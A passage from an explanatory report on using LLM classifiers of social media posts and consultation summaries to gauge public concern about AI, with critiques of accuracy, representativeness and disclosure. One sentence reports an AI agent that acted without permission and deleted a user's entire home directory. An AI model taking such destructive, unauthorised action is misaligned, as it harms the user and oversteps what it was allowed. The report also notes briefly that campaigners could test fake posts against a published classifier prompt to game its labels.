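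ISED published almost no figures for how many people held each view, so BetaKit counted keywords in the published answers. It found economic benefits mentioned in 35.6% and harms in 34.6%. The count is useful, but much of the result depends on which words were chosen. "Ethical" and "privacy" counted towards harms, so an answer praising Canada's lead in ethical AI research would have counted as a mention of harm. Words such as "investment" appear in the questions, and people tend to repeat a question's wording in their answers. Different word lists could easily have put either benefits or harms several points ahead.

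Summaries can also hide disagreement. ISED used its LLMs' output in drafting the summary, sometimes word for word. The political scientist Attard-Frost argues in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the summary turns conflicting demands into a "false consensus". The law professor Geist (2026) examined the 32 expert reports that ISED summarised in the same way in *An Illusion of Consensus*. Some of the experts wanted regulation quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. ISED's version presented trust as an objective that everyone shared. Geist's comparison relied on summaries by two chatbots, which might have exaggerated the disagreements, but readers can check it against the expert reports, which the government has published.

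The definition of a target matters just as much when researchers collect posts. Rowe and colleagues counted a hypothetical harm only if the author clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress, so a post that calmly argued that AI could wipe out humanity would not qualify. Their rule makes sense for a study of harm to users. But an official who read the results as a ranking of public fears would conclude that few people worry about catastrophe, partly because the rule excluded calm posts about it.

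### Which decisions the evidence supports

How much accuracy officials need depends on how they will use the result. A false alarm that leads someone to read 200 posts wastes an afternoon. One that leads to a new law can do a lot of damage, as can a result that wrongly reassures officials about a serious harm.

| Use | What it requires | Does the evidence support it? | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|
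| Finding new complaints | Some genuine posts that people have read | Yes | Question the company, open an inquiry, add a question to a survey |
| Watching for sudden changes | Unchanged collection and labelling, and a record of normal variation | Partly | Read that week's posts, bring forward a poll |
| Estimating shares | Fresh human labels for posts, and a survey for the public | For posts, yes; for the public, no | Compare arguments within a forum |
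| Claiming a mandate | A representative sample and a question about the policy itself | No | Commission a poll |

Rowe and colleagues' study is a good example of using an LLM to find complaints. They started with 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, in the 1,000 subreddits with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm. The LLM picked out 575,000 that described harm or distress, extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged duplicates and arranged the result into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The subcategories include pay algorithms that gig workers consider unfair and AI agents that act without permission, such as one that deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away.

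The labels are good enough for this purpose but not for counting posts. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. They found 15 mistakes among the accepted posts and one among the rejected, for a reported precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.97. At that precision, about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts don't describe AI harm. The reported recall is also too high, because the sample was split evenly but the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If it was wrong about one rejected post in 50, it missed roughly 100,000 posts, and recall was nearer 80%. That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single mistake in the sample.

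These problems matter little to a regulator who wants to know what has started going wrong, because someone will read the posts before acting and the false ones will be obvious. A bigger weakness is that the LLM built its categories from only the 20,000 most common of about 43,000 merged descriptions. A new harm is rare at first, so its descriptions could be among those left out. Adding a list of rare descriptions that are growing quickly would help.

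The study also tends to miss harms to society. The team compared its categories with an expert list of 24 risks from MIT and found 13 fully covered, 8 partly covered and 3 missing, including the concentration of power. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the author personally, and few people can trace a loss of democratic control to a specific event in their own lives. Rowe and colleagues call the method a scouting tool and don't claim that it represents public concern.

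Meaningful spikes are harder to identify live than in hindsight. Rowe and colleagues looked back over 18 months and matched spikes in grief to events they already knew about, but an official watching live would also see spikes that meant nothing. If a dashboard tracks 47 harms and raises an alert whenever a weekly count is so high that chance alone would produce it in only one week in 40, it will raise about 61 false alerts a year. A stricter threshold of one week in 1,000 cuts that to two or three but delays real alerts. If a harm normally gets about 100 posts a week and the count starts rising by five each week, the looser threshold would typically trigger after four weeks and the stricter one after six or seven. Real posts come in bursts because one news story sets off many of them, so false alerts would be more common than this.

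In the earlier comparisons, shares estimated from posts agreed with polls on local data centres but not on AI in general. An official can't tell in advance whether the shares for a new subject will agree with polls.

Even a perfect measure of worry wouldn't give policymakers a mandate, because it wouldn't show what people want the government to do. Someone afraid of losing their job to AI might want retraining, a tax on automation, a ban, or no government action, and a classifier trained to find worry would give their posts the same label in every case.

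### What a dashboard should publish

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, has worked on this problem for over a decade. Its task force report, *Social media in public opinion research* (Link, Murphy et al., 2014), examined how researchers could draw reliable and valid insights from posts. In an AAPOR webinar, *Social Media and Public Opinion Research*, Emery (2019) noted that researchers collected, filtered and reported such data in widely varying ways, and recommended assessing the quality of the search terms and following a reporting standard. *Disclosure standards for social media and generative artificial intelligence research* (Kostygina, 2023) proposed a reporting standard that also covers generative AI.

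A journal template, *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements*, requires authors to describe every data source, including posts scraped from social media, and to explain why any required item doesn't apply. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), comes with a tool for disclosing the use of AI. AAPOR's June 2026 code of ethics defines participants in opinion research as human beings and treats AI-generated responses separately. On that principle, a dashboard should estimate how many of its posts were written by people.

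These standards apply to researchers, and even researchers often fall short. *Understanding Secondary Data Reporting* examined papers that reused two social media collections. Few linked to the original data, and authors seldom shared the data they had processed. Nobody seems to hold the operators of public dashboards to any of this. A policymaker can still ask for the following, and official bodies and researchers have already published most of it somewhere:

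- The exact target, the definition of each label and the full prompt. Rowe and colleagues released all their prompts. ISED reported "at least a 90% success rate" in sorting answers, but not its prompts or how it had defined success.
- The search terms, forums and exclusions, with an estimate of how many relevant posts the search misses.
- A recent check against human labels, showing for each label how many posts the classifier missed and how many it flagged wrongly, and how often the humans agreed with each other. Makinson and colleagues published counts of the themes that reviewers added and removed.
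- The number of posts and of separate authors behind each figure, the share from the largest forum, and the number of template or near-identical posts. DSIT counted the templates in the copyright consultation.
- The date of every change to the model, prompt or sources, with old posts relabelled so that the line is comparable.
- The nearest survey result, with its date and exact question.
- Enough data for someone else to recount. BetaKit could challenge ISED's summary only because ISED had published the answers.

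Publishing posts in full can expose the people who wrote them, so Rowe and colleagues release summaries and paraphrase their quotations. Attard-Frost warns that ISED's dataset contains job descriptions and anecdotes that could identify people even without names. Publishing the classifier's prompt is also risky, because a campaigner can test fake posts against it until the posts get the label the campaigner wants. Outsiders can't judge the labels without the prompt, so an operator could still publish it and show the rules for detecting fake accounts only to an independent auditor.
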